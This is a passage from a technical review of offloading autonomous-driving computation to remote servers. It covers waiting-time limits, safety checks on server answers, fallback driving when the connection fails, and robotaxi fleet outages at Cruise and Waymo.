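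Advice expires after at most 2 seconds, or 5 seconds for a lane change. Before changing lanes, the car also checks that the target lane runs in the same direction and has 20 metres free ahead and 10 metres behind. Because this check uses the current scene, old advice is much less dangerous, and "move left" can still be useful several seconds later if the car confirms that the left lane is free.

The first experiment had four scenarios in CARLA with ten runs each: a clear road, a vehicle in the next lane, an obstacle in the car's own lane, and a roadworks closure. Both versions with cloud access completed all 40 runs. The onboard-only version completed 30, because it stopped at all ten closures and never changed lanes. No version crashed. Querying the cloud only when needed took 183 requests, compared with 399 when querying it about every 3 seconds.

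Ma and colleagues then repeated a roadworks scenario with worse connections. The closure appeared 5 seconds into each run, and each version drove the scenario 20 times on each network.

| Network | Completed, asking every 3 s | Completed, asking when needed | Emergency braking, asking every 3 s | Emergency braking, asking when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 18 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 ms added | 16 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
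| 1,000 ms added, 10% of data lost | 13 | 13 | 17 | 5 |

On the worst network, the car that asked for advice every 3 seconds needed its emergency brake in 17 of 20 runs. It had no onboard vision-language model, so it kept going until the advice arrived or the brake engaged. The car with an onboard model slowed or stopped by itself and needed the brake in 5 runs, but it took longer to change lanes, averaging 11.2 seconds compared with 7.5. In 9 of its 13 failures across all three networks, it had completed or nearly completed the evasive manoeuvre but did not get past the closure in time, often because the onboard model still treated the roadworks as a hazard. A cautious onboard model makes it safer to wait for late advice, but it can also prevent the car from acting on good advice.

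The emergency brake used exact positions from the simulator, so it never missed an obstacle, unlike a real system, which might. Ma and colleagues also note that the tests had no pedestrians, traffic lights, dense traffic or bad weather, and say the results do not establish safety on real roads. The two slower connections had randomly varying delays, and the slowest also lost some data, but none of the three had a lasting outage like the one in a tunnel.

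Fast-slow designs avoid some of the trouble with two detectors because the remote model never replaces the onboard model's detections. For the same reason, they lose the main benefit that TURBO aims for. A remote model that sends advice once every few seconds cannot correct the onboard detector in time when it misses a pedestrian 15 metres away.

Cars that run both models also need a capable onboard computer. The small onboard model that Ma and colleagues tested has about four billion parameters, and their results don't include the cost or energy of running it. The hardware savings for these cars are still unmeasured.

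## Deciding how long it is safe to wait

To save battery power, a car has to leave its onboard model idle while it uses the server's results. It then needs a rule for how long to wait for a late result before starting that model. The right limit changes from moment to moment, because a car can safely wait longer on an empty road than behind a braking lorry.

### Turning a position into a waiting time

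EnergyShield, the system by Odema and colleagues, calculates the limit from the car's position relative to the nearest obstacle. It uses a barrier function, a formula whose value is positive when the car is in a safe state and negative when it is not. EnergyShield draws a circle of radius R around the obstacle, which the car must not enter, and calculates

h = (σ × cos(ξ / 2) + 1 − σ) / R − 1 / r

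Here r is the distance to the obstacle. The angle ξ is 0° when the car heads straight away from the obstacle and 180° when it heads straight at it. The constant σ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the car's geometry and steering limit. Setting h to zero gives the smallest safe distance for each heading. With a 4-metre circle and σ = 0.5, a car needs 4 metres when driving away, 4.7 metres when driving past and 8 metres when heading straight at the obstacle. The formula leaves out speed, so it holds only up to a maximum speed that engineers fix in advance.

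Software called a shield checks every steering command against this function. The value of h may fall as the car approaches the obstacle, but the closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If a command would break this rule, the shield replaces it with a sharper turn. A car that starts with h above zero and follows the rule provably never enters the circle.

While the car waits for the server, it holds its last command, so the shield cannot correct anything. EnergyShield therefore works out how long the car can hold that command before h could possibly reach zero. The limit is the time t that solves

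√2 × A × B × t × e^(C × t) = h

The left-hand side is the most that h can have changed after t seconds. B is how fast the car's distance, heading and speed are changing when the wait begins. A is an upper limit on how strongly h reacts to those changes, and C is an upper limit on how quickly that rate can increase. EnergyShield works in steps of 20 ms. It rounds t down to whole steps and subtracts one, because its position estimate is already one step old. A result of 112 ms, or 5.6 steps, therefore allows a wait of four steps, or 80 ms. To save energy, the car can read the limit from a small stored table instead of solving the equation each time.

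One round of offloading goes as follows.

1. The car starts with a fresh onboard estimate of its distance and heading.
2. The shield corrects the current steering command if necessary, and the car holds it.
3. The table gives the maximum wait for that position and command.
4. A separate estimator predicts the server's response time. If the prediction is longer than the maximum wait, or the maximum wait is less than one step, the car computes onboard immediately.
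5. Otherwise the car sends its sensor data and waits.
6. If the answer arrives in time, the car applies it. If time runs out, the onboard computer runs the driving network while the car holds the old command for one more step.

The onboard networks run at the end of every round, even after a successful answer, so that the next round starts with a fresh position. Liu, Chen and colleagues' method also sets a timer, but it uses a fixed deadline, whereas EnergyShield sets a new deadline for each situation. A bad prediction in step 4 wastes energy but does not endanger the car, because it cannot extend the maximum wait.

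### What EnergyShield saved in simulation

Odema and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator on a 100-metre stretch of motorway with four pedestrians as obstacles, doing 35 runs per setting. In "eager" mode, the car starts a new round as soon as an answer arrives. In "uniform" mode, it always waits the maximum time before starting the next round, so it makes fewer decisions and uses less energy. The table gives the energy saved compared with running the networks onboard all the time.

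| Situation | Eager (%) | Uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shield off | 20 | 40 |
| Shield on | 24 | 55 |
| Less than 4 m from an obstacle | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| More than 20 m from an obstacle | 33 | 67 |

The savings apply only to the energy the networks use. Odema and colleagues cite research in which onboard computing cuts a vehicle's range by up to 15%. If EnergyShield could offload all of that computing, saving 24 to 55% of its energy would restore about 4 to 8% of the range.

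The car completed every run without a collision when the shield was on, compared with 66% of runs when it was off, or 23% when the researchers also shifted the pedestrians at random. The networks were running onboard when those collisions happened, so the driving network itself was poor and the shield made up for it. Three other driving networks also completed every run with the shield on. These results are good evidence that the shield works, but they show little about how dangerous a late answer would be without it.

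Even in the safer situations, the limit on waiting was typically 80 to 100 ms, and one upload packet in a hundred in central Copenhagen took longer than that to travel one way. The energy savings also depend on a fast server. On a good simulated Wi-Fi link, the uniform mode used 45% as much energy as onboard computing. When a queue at the server added 50 ms, that rose to 93%, because the car mostly stopped offloading.

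The proof covers one fixed obstacle and assumes that the perception network gives the car's exact position, that the wheels turn instantly, and that the onboard computer can run both networks within one 20 ms step. In the tests, the positions came straight from the simulator. If the perception network missed a pedestrian on a real road, the calculation would leave that pedestrian out, and the table could allow a long wait when the car should not wait at all. The proof also does not cover other traffic, so the shield could steer around a pedestrian into an occupied lane. A car that can run everything onboard in 20 ms needs the server only to save energy, so this design does not help cars whose computers are too weak to run the large model.

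A shield of this kind should run in the car. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compared a barrier function next to the machine with one built into a remote planner. The local one tolerated larger disturbances because it had fresh measurements. The remote planner moved the machine more efficiently because it looked ahead, but was safe only under smaller disturbances. The paper proposes using both, and simulates this on a three-joint robot arm.

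### A waiting time from the distance to other traffic

The research group at Ulm University works with other moving vehicles, which EnergyShield's proof leaves out. Its car offloads only the planning of its path and keeps object detection on board. Dehler and colleagues decide when offloading is acceptable using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the Intel company Mobileye proposed. Under its rule for following, a car must keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes abruptly. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) writes out the distance as

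d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − w² / (2 × c)

where ρ is the response time, v the speed of the following car and w the speed of the vehicle ahead. The following car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula includes acceleration because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the rule allows any behaviour during the response time and so has to cover the worst one. This is pessimistic for a car following its last planned path. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had already used this distance to score onboard computers by their response time.

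Dehler and colleagues calculate the gap a car needs behind the vehicle ahead, using their response times of 0.319 seconds for onboard planning and 0.450 seconds for offloaded planning. Suppose both vehicles are driving at 50 km/h, the car behind accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². The car behind then needs a gap of 18.9 metres when it plans onboard and 21.7 metres when it offloads. If it switches from offloaded to onboard planning, it needs 20.0 metres, because the switch adds 0.054 seconds to the onboard response time.

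| Gap at 50 km/h | State | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Over 21.7 m | Safe | Offloads planning |
| 20.0 to 21.7 m | Guarded | Keeps offloading, but wakes the onboard planner at a low rate |
| Under 20.0 m | Dangerous | Switches to the onboard planner and brakes |

The new part is the guarded state, in which the gap is already too short for the offloaded response time but the car can still switch back and brake in time. In this state, the car sets the onboard planner's braking parameters in advance and runs the planner slowly, so it only has to speed the planner up if the gap shrinks further. This preparation cuts the average switch from 96 ms to 54 ms, which shortens the distance travelled during the switch by 0.6 metres at 50 km/h. These are averages, so the calculation doesn't cover unusually slow switches.

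The rule for starting to offload is looser than the rule for continuing. A car that is planning onboard may start offloading if the gap is safe for the onboard response time. With a gap of 19 metres, it would start offloading, fail the next check and switch straight back to onboard planning. Using the same threshold for both decisions would avoid this.

In simulation, Dehler and colleagues compared this rule with their two earlier frameworks in six scenarios, running each ten times. The new rule offloaded for less time, especially at junctions, and spent far less time offloading in dangerous situations. The reduction in dangerous situations is expected, because the rule uses the same formula to determine when to stop offloading as the study used to measure danger. The guarded state lasted 15.5 time steps on average before the situation became dangerous, which was enough to prepare the onboard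 planner.

Eight later drives in Ulm used a dedicated 5G network and a second vehicle that deliberately got in the way. The response times were raised to 0.789 seconds onboard and 0.870 seconds offloaded. Part of the increase covers real sensors and object detection, and 0.3 seconds of it served only to make critical situations easier to provoke. The car entered the guarded state and returned to the safe one seven times, which avoided seven unnecessary switches. It went from guarded to dangerous six times and directly from safe to dangerous four times, so four of the ten switches had no preparation and would have needed the longer switching time. The drives tested how the car reacts to traffic but did not test a lost connection.

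### Checks on the answers

The Ulm system has separate checks for the network. *A Generic Service-Oriented Function Offloading Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (Dehler and Buchholz, 2026) describes SOFOF, the software that starts and stops offloading. The car returns to its own planner if a path arrives more than 50 ms after the server created it, or if more than 100 ms pass between one path and the next.

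The test car drove through a junction 15 times, offloading for about 220 metres each time. The planned paths took 11.9 ms to arrive on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 ms. The 50 ms limit was almost 13 standard deviations above the average, so if delays followed a bell curve, the car would almost never have reached it. It reached the limit on two of the 15 drives, in little more than 3 km of offloaded driving. Both times the onboard planner took over, and the passengers noticed nothing. Rare long delays evidently have different causes from everyday variation, so the average and standard deviation are a poor basis for choosing a limit.

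An ordinary handover may be enough to exceed the limit. If a typical interruption of 40 to 60 ms delays a path that would otherwise take 12 ms, the path arrives after 52 to 72 ms. A longer limit would let the car tolerate handovers, but the car would also take longer to detect a real outage. In simulation, Dehler and Buchholz varied the permitted gap between paths from 10 to 150 ms. Longer gaps generally let the car offload for longer, which was one of their reasons for choosing 100 ms.

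The delay check starts counting when the server creates the path, so it leaves out the time the car's data took to reach the server. If the uplink stalls while the downlink still works, as happened on the rural route near Aalborg, the server could go on planning from old data and send paths that arrive on time but ignore a new obstacle. The server ends the session only when the car's latest position message is more than two seconds old, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Engineers could fix the delay check by stamping each path with the time its sensor data was captured and having the car check the data's age.

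MUFASA, another framework from Ulm, checks the content of the answers. Dehler, Schumann and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* and designed it mainly to guard against corrupted or manipulated data. It covers both tracking and planning. The checks run in sequence, and some run only when earlier ones are inconclusive.

1. The car matches the object tracks from the server with its own detections, to find objects that don't exist.
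2. It compares the path with its map and rejects a path that leaves the route.
3. It tests the path for collisions with the tracks over the next 1.8 seconds of driving, assuming that every object keeps its speed and direction.
4. It tests the path against its raw detections, within its emergency braking distance.
5. It tests the path against a grid map, which divides the surroundings into small squares and marks those that lidar or radar found occupied.

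If one of these checks fails, the car stops all offloading, starts its own software and waits before it tries offloading again. The wait was 10 seconds in most of the simulations, and the paper recommends a longer one for real roads.

The researchers simulated three attacks, ten times each: a wrong map on the server, empty object lists and invented objects. The car crashed or failed to reach its destination in some runs without the checks, but never with them. In a later test with up to 30 other vehicles and random attacks, the checks found 43 problems and no attack succeeded. But in a ten-minute simulation without attacks, the checks reduced the time the car spent offloading its planning from 105 to 55 seconds, partly because of the waiting time after each alarm. It is unclear how many of those alarms were justified.

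MUFASA would also catch some stale paths, because a path that runs into an object the car currently detects fails the fourth check. All of this depends on a detector that always runs onboard. A car that offloaded its object detection would have much less to compare the server's answers with.

### How long the car takes to react when the link dies

The 0.450 seconds that the Ulm car uses for offloaded planning is a fixed value for a working connection. When the link dies, the car's reaction to a new hazard takes

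age of the last answer + time to notice the loss + switching time + onboard response time

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes just after the sensors capture the data for the last answer that gets through. That answer takes effect up to 0.450 seconds later and does not account for the braking. The car then needs 0.1 seconds to notice that no new path has come, 0.054 seconds to switch if its planner is partly active, and 0.319 seconds to respond onboard. The total is 0.92 seconds, twice the fixed value. The 0.865 seconds worked out earlier for an unprepared switch becomes 0.965, because a hazard that appears just after one capture is not recorded until the next, a cycle later.

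The time it takes to notice a failure depends on the detection method. Dettinger and colleagues shut down servers in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a standard tool for running programs on many machines. Kubernetes took about 30 seconds to mark a failed server as unavailable, and a restarted server needed about 15 seconds before it could work again. A purpose-built check found failures in 0.5 to 2 seconds. The table shows what each method would mean for a car that relied on it alone.

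| How the car learns of the loss | Time to notice (s) | Total reaction (s) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, working link | – | 0.45 | 6 |
| Missing path, planner half awake | 0.1 | 0.92 | 13 |
| Missing path, planner idle | 0.1 | 0.97 | 13 |
| Purpose-built server check, planner idle | 0.5 to 2 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 19 to 40 |
| Kubernetes, planner idle | about 30 | about 31 | about 430 |

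A car has no reason to wait for Kubernetes to detect a failure, because it can measure the time since it last received a path. It needs a running timer for this, because a check that measures the gap only when the next path arrives would miss an outage that never ends. Server-side detection still matters because the cluster may keep assigning cars to a failed machine until it marks that machine as failed, and each of those cars would have to detect the failure separately.

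Using a response time of 0.92 seconds in the formula increases the example gap at 50 km/h from 21.7 to 32.6 metres. Keeping that distance all the time would use up road space and encourage other drivers to cut in. The argument for the smaller gap is that the longer reaction time applies only to hazards that appear in the 0.6 seconds or so between the last useful capture and the end of the switch. A car that loses its link 20 times an hour spends about 12 seconds an hour in that window, or 0.3% of its driving time. But lost links and hazards tend to coincide, so the risk is greater than if hazards were spread evenly over the drive. If the onboard planner ran in every cycle, the car would react within about 0.42 seconds even at the worst moment. Leaving the planner idle therefore adds up to about half a second to the reaction time, or 7 metres at 50 km/h.

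EnergyShield does not require the car to detect whether an answer is late or lost, because the onboard network runs in either case when the time is up.

SOFOF also has a sensible rule for going back to the server. The car asks to offload only after receiving an offer, and the server makes an offer only after receiving the car's position message, so offloading cannot restart until data has passed in both directions. The scheme by Schönberger and colleagues lacks this sign of recovery.

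### Stopping before the gap

If a car could predict a gap in the connection, it could start its planner in advance, and the only remaining delay would be the onboard response time. This is easy for tunnels. A car at 80 km/h that stops offloading 100 metres before the entrance has 4.5 seconds to start its planner and check that it works. SOFOF already has a simple version of such a rule. Its server stores the outline of the area where offloading is allowed, for example where the connection is good. It uses the car's route and current speed to estimate how long the car will stay inside, and refuses the offloading request if that time is too short to be worthwhile.

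Coverage maps could extend the idea to the whole road network, but the public ones are too coarse. The industry's worldwide map combines outlines supplied by operators into squares of about 265 metres, according to *A global mobile network coverage raster product at 1km resolution, 1999–2030* (2026). A car at 80 km/h takes 12 seconds to cross one. In any given edition, fewer than half of the countries had an update from their main operator within the previous two years. Official maps in Finland and Sweden usually show only whether each place has coverage, according to *Rural Connectivity Inequalities in Finland and Sweden* (2025), so a car cannot use them to estimate the likely delay. Mobile maps also often overstate coverage, according to a 2019 report by the American telecommunications regulator cited in *Quality of Coverage (QoC)* (2025).

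Maps based on measured signal are better. For *An Evidence-Based Decision Framework for Retiring Roadside Traveler Information Infrastructure*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026) drove four roads in Maryland with phones on three networks and recorded the signal every second. They warn that an average over a whole road can hide a gap in one network. A map of the best network at each point doesn't help a car that subscribes to a different one. Their results hold only for the dates, weather, foliage and traffic of the drives.

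Chen and colleagues treat a place without measurements as unknown rather than filling it in with the road's average, and note that discarding incomplete records can remove the weakest spots. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* reports an example from Modena, where 5G nominally covered the whole test route. The blank stretches in its 5G map were places where the signal had dropped below the logging threshold and the connection came and went. An offloading map should therefore treat a blank as a coverage gap until a car has measured the connection there.

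Engineers use forecasts of network quality to predict what a map cannot show, such as a cell being full at half past five. Stenhammar, Fodor and Fischione (2026), in *Joint Clustering and Prediction of the Quality of Service*, distinguish forecasts for the next few seconds, which can guide handovers, from those for the next minutes, which can anticipate crowding, and those for hours or days, which help operators plan. Forecasting gets harder as the horizon lengthens. Models also go out of date. For example, one trained in moderate traffic becomes less accurate when changes in commuting patterns bring more interference and handovers.

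Stenhammar and colleagues forecast delay and signal strength an hour ahead for groups of similar cells. In simulation, their average error was 9 to 27% smaller than that of separate models for each cell. They forecast a probability distribution, so an operator can read off the chance that the delay will stay below a limit. But the method assumes that delays or their logarithms follow a bell curve, and given the rare long delays on the Ulm drives, its forecasts of the slowest cases may be unreliable. A car can use such a forecast to avoid offloading in a certain cell at rush hour, but not to predict a handover ten seconds away.

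Over shorter horizons, data from the vehicle ahead is useful for predicting connection quality. *Improving QoS Prediction in Urban V2X Networks* (Partani, Zentarra and colleagues, 2025) reports that every type of model predicted download speeds in Berlin better with data from a vehicle driving in front. The study did not predict upload speeds, which matter most for offloading. *Proactive URLLC Adaptation for Connected Vehicles Through ML-Based Channel Prediction* (2026) reports that neural networks forecast a weakening signal much better than cautious estimates based on past values, but its results come from a simulated city with a single vehicle and no interference. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026), a survey, concludes that forecasts of connection speed can be highly accurate if the car measures its signal properly. It suggests responding to them with measures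 such as a longer following distance, a different route or a change of network.

Network forecasts can become wrong when vehicles react to them, and *PRATA* (2025) points out that predictions usually ignore this. If fifty cars learn that a cell is about to fill up and all move to its neighbour, the neighbour fills up instead. *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review, finds that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether forecasting models work in another city, or how often they cause false or late handover decisions.

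The most relevant test so far took place on a Taipei metro line, where severe connection breakdowns caused 58% of lost download packets. *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* tested whether six models could predict these breakdowns from the signal strengths that an ordinary phone records. Each model made a prediction ten times a second.

| Model and horizon | Warnings that were right (%) | Share of the time before breakdowns with a warning (%) |
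|---|---|---|
| CNN, 1 second | 27 | 81 |
| CNN, 2 seconds | 75 | 91 |
| TimesNet, 3 seconds | 83 | 87 |

The CNN is a small neural network of a type long used for images, and TimesNet is a newer design for time series. The paper's accuracy figures imply that TimesNet gave false warnings for about 16 seconds an hour. If a warning only activates the onboard planner, false warnings do almost no harm, and a car should react to every warning. Acting on any single warning covered all 23 breakdowns in the data, while requiring two in a row covered only 65 to 74% and requiring three covered 13 to 22%.

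These figures are probably optimistic for a car, since a train is the easier case and the 23 breakdowns came from one line and one operator. The researchers also had too few breakdowns to set aside data for a final test, so they report results on the data they used to decide when to stop training. They count a breakdown as predicted even if the only warning comes a tenth of a second before it, though that is still enough time to bring the planner to its half-awake state. Some of the missed predictions came just before abrupt drops in the signal. A lorry pulling in front of the car or a sharp corner between tall buildings would cause similar drops, so even a car with good forecasts needs the timer that detects a missing path.

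## When the onboard system cannot carry on alone

A car that notices a lost connection in time still needs a safe way to respond. If its onboard model recognises obstacles later or reacts more slowly than the remote one, the car can slow down, keep a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, leave the road or stop where it is. Stopping can be the most dangerous of these options on a fast road or in a tunnel.

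### Driving slower and keeping a longer gap

The stopping condition used earlier also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop in time. If the detector recognises an obstacle at distance s, the car responds within T and it brakes at a, that speed is

v = √(a² × T² + 2 × a × s) − a × T

The table gives the result in km/h, rounded down, for a car that brakes at 7 m/s².

| Distance at which the detector recognises the obstacle (m) | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1 s | Response in 2 s |
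|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 108 | 97 | 80 |
| 60 | 92 | 82 | 65 |
| 40 | 73 | 63 | 48 |
| 20 | 48 | 40 | 28 |

Halving the detection distance from 80 to 40 metres lowers the safe speed by about a third. Doubling the response time from half a second to a second reduces it by only a tenth at 80 metres, but by nearly a fifth at 20 metres. Late detection by the fallback is therefore a bigger problem than slow reaction on a fast road, and the difference shrinks in town. A wet road that halves the braking force lowers the 92 km/h in the table to 67.

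Slowing down also takes time. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 2.2 seconds and 62 metres to get from 108 to 92 km/h, and until then it is too fast for its onboard detector. It can slow down in advance for a tunnel on the map, but not for an outage that comes without warning.

Slowing down does not help if the onboard model cannot recognise a certain kind of object at any distance. For those objects, the car depends on lidar or radar, which can detect something solid without identifying it.

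A slower fallback also needs a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, with the same braking values as before, the gap needed at 50 km/h grows from 21.7 to 34.4 metres if the fallback responds in 1 second instead of the offloaded planner's 0.45. A car with only 21.7 metres can slow to 40 km/h, where that gap is enough. The vehicle ahead then pulls away, and after about five seconds the car has its 34.4 metres and can speed up again. In dense traffic, another driver may move into the space first. The longer gap also protects only against the vehicle ahead, not against a cyclist coming from a side street.

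### Leaving the road or stopping in the lane

If the onboard model cannot drive safely even at low speed, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which it endangers itself and others as little as possible. It should stop somewhere like the hard shoulder, a lay-by or a quiet side street rather than in the middle lane.

Reaching a good place to stop may be harder for the onboard model than continuing to drive. A car in the middle lane must find a gap in the traffic beside and behind it before changing lanes, perhaps twice. The onboard-only version in the simulations by Ma and colleagues never changed lanes. The car may also have to travel some distance on its own. At 80 km/h, it would take 90 seconds to reach an exit 2 km ahead, which is 900 rounds of the driving loop without a response from the remote server.

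The remote planner could send an escape route with every normal path, like the stored emergency plan that Schafhalter and colleagues tested. The location of the hard shoulder would remain valid for some time, but traffic moves, so the car would still have to check with its own sensors that the way is clear.

When a car that cannot carry on alone stops in its lane, the drivers behind it have to react. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react, the slow end of the human range that Schafhalter and colleagues cite, needs 62 metres to stop a car that brakes at 7 m/s² and 88 metres to stop a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s². Drivers often cannot see that far around a bend or behind a lorry.

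### Stopping in a tunnel

Stopping in the lane is more dangerous in a tunnel. Many tunnels have no hard shoulder, and the walls leave other drivers little room to swerve. If the tunnel has no antennas, the car cannot report that it has stopped, and the passengers' phones have no signal. Remote staff get no camera images and know only where the car was when it lost signal.

In an area without a connection, a car that stops to wait for one will be stuck until someone fetches it, because the connection returns only outside the area. Waiting makes sense elsewhere, but a car should enter such an area only if it can drive out using its onboard system alone.

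Driving out of a tunnel is easier than most driving because there are rarely junctions, parked cars or pedestrians, and the car mainly has to follow its lane and stop for queues. According to the table, a model that recognises obstacles at only 20 metres and responds within a second can do this at 40 km/h, which takes 72 seconds in an 800-metre tunnel. But driving at that speed is hazardous when the surrounding traffic is moving at 80 km/h.

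The car must make the decision early enough to stop before the entrance. From 80 km/h, gentle braking takes 123 metres, and each second spent checking the onboard planner adds 22. Stopping the offloading 100 metres before the entrance, as in the earlier example, leaves time to start the planner but not to stop comfortably if it fails to start. About 150 metres would be enough for a one-second check and a gentle stop.

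If a car loses its connection in the tunnel, the operator's server can use the time it entered to estimate when it should reappear, and raise an alarm if it is overdue. This brings help sooner, although a driver may already have hit the stopped car.

### Views that only the roadside has

A better onboard computer can run a larger model, but it cannot recover what the car's sensors never recorded. If a row of parked vans hides an oncoming car, a sensor on a traffic-light pole may be the only one with a view of it. The edge system Conductor helps in such cases by combining data from a pole sensor with data from several cars.

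Landle and colleagues classify every possible failure in their system by its effect on the planner: a missing threat, stale state or a wrong trajectory.

A missing threat is a road user who does not appear in the shared picture. The detector may have failed, or the server, which combines data from only a few cars to stay on time, may have left out the one car that saw the person. Either can happen even with a perfect connection. At a junction where the roadside sensor had wide blind spots, data from four randomly chosen cars revealed 28% of the objects hidden from the sensor. Conductor's method of choosing the cars raised this to 35%, and the best possible choice reached 37%. Even then, most hidden objects stayed hidden, so a car must not treat an empty area in the picture as clear road.

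Stale state is a correct picture of the car's surroundings that arrives too late, such as one the server built by combining data from every car at a busy junction. The car can detect this failure on its own because each picture has a timestamp.

A car can locate a road user correctly and still predict its path wrongly. Conductor's server cannot run its neural predictor on every object in time, so for a few low-risk ones it extends their recent motion in a straight line. These forecasts were 2.4 metres off after one second and 9 metres off after three, compared with 4.2 metres after three seconds for fresh forecasts from the neural predictor. The straight-line sample was small, 53 of 6,469 forecasts. A car that has just lost the connection faces the same problem with every hidden road user, because it can only extend the last known motion. Errors in a sensor's position or clock also make road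 users appear in the wrong place. A clock that is 0.1 seconds off shifts the apparent position of a car travelling at 13 m/s by 1.3 metres.

When the roadside view disappears, the car can drive as if every hidden space might contain someone, much as careful human drivers do. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² has to stay below about 32 km/h. If the van is 5 metres ahead, the car has to stay below about 20 km/h.

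Slowing down works less well against a hidden, fast-moving vehicle. If a left turn takes 4 seconds and oncoming cars travel at 13 m/s, the turning car needs a clear view of 52 metres however slowly it approaches. It can edge forward until it has that view, or give up the turn and take another route. In one of Landle and colleagues' comparisons, each car combined the shared data itself on a map centred on its own position. The map covered crossing traffic only about 2.7 seconds before a possible collision. This setup led to crashes in 11 of 21 runs, whereas Conductor succeeded in nine of ten runs at each of the two junction types.

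As with a remote detector, the safest rule is that the shared picture may make the car more careful but never less careful. If a car takes a blind turn faster because a roadside sensor detects nobody there, it could hit someone the sensor missed. Under this rule, roadside sensors save much less time than they could and mostly give warnings, as they already do in the Chinese pilot cities.

### One fault, many vehicles

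Cars that offload share base stations, operators and servers, so a fault in any of these affects all the cars at once. In Conductor, a single late picture leaves every car at the junction with an old one.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 has no connection for 1% of the day. If the outages are unrelated, about 40 cars are in fallback at any moment, scattered over several cities. If the outages all come from one server region, all 4,000 cars are in fallback at the same time, for about 14 minutes a day. Each car is offline for the same total time in both cases, but in the second the cars may block one another and all need help at once.

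Remote staff cannot keep up if many cars need help at once. Waymo's reported staffing works out at one person for every 43 cars. If all the cars asked for help at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

A second mobile operator helps only if it has spare capacity. In the 5G-Advanced cell calculated earlier, with ten cars, the rare long waits were 61 ms, well within the 84 ms that the compact network leaves for them. If a neighbouring operator fails and its ten cars move over, the cell holds twenty and the rare waits rise to 155 ms, which is too long even for the ten cars whose own operator is still working. Servers need spare capacity too. If either of two regions must be able to take over the other's cars, neither can run at more than half its capacity, which reduces the saving from sharing GPUs.

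Delays also depend on whether the base station broadcasts one picture to every car or sends each car its own copy. Landle and colleagues assume a broadcast, which they estimate takes 9 ms. When they simulated separate copies with 24 units at the junction, only 37% of the packets arrived in time, and one in twenty took more than 301 ms. With 31 units, 22% arrived in time.

### Robotaxis that stopped because a remote service failed

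Several robotaxi fleets have blocked roads after losing or overloading a remote service. The cars ran their neural networks onboard, and the trouble lay, or probably lay, with remote human assistance or a central fleet system. These cases are therefore evidence of how fleets behave when a shared service stops responding, but not of how often a late detection causes a crash. A fleet that offloaded its perception would depend on such a service many times a second.

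The clearest cases come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, in San Francisco. WIRED reported, based on internal messages, that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped working over a 90-minute period on 28 June 2022 after they lost contact with a company server. Up to 20 of them blocked downtown streets, and some stopped on pedestrian crossings. On 18 May, the company had lost contact with its entire fleet. Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic* reports that the May outage lasted 20 minutes and that staff had to retrieve each car manually after the June failure. It also cites an anonymous employee's letter to the California regulator, which said Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity". The letter is one person's account, but the June outage shows that a server fault can strand cars whose sensors and computers still work.

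A later Cruise jam does not belong on this list. In August 2023, about ten cars blocked two streets in San Francisco's North Beach. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise blamed a music festival for using up wireless bandwidth. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* reports that Cruise then withdrew this explanation, and that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote adviser while others queued behind it.

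On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, states that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm these requests rose far above the usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at junctions, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to move it.

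The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams, so they overstate the effect of slow answers. But the mechanism resembles that of a crowded mobile cell, where waits jump once demand approaches capacity. Most cars got through, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks and warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff, but Waymo's account gives the backlog as the cause and does not mention lost connections. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

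The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. At a city hearing, officials watched video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo says it knows of two cars that responders moved during the peak of the power cut.

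Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. During the power cut, it also sent its cars a command to pull over and park. That command depended on a network, so an operator could not rely on it if the connection failed completely.

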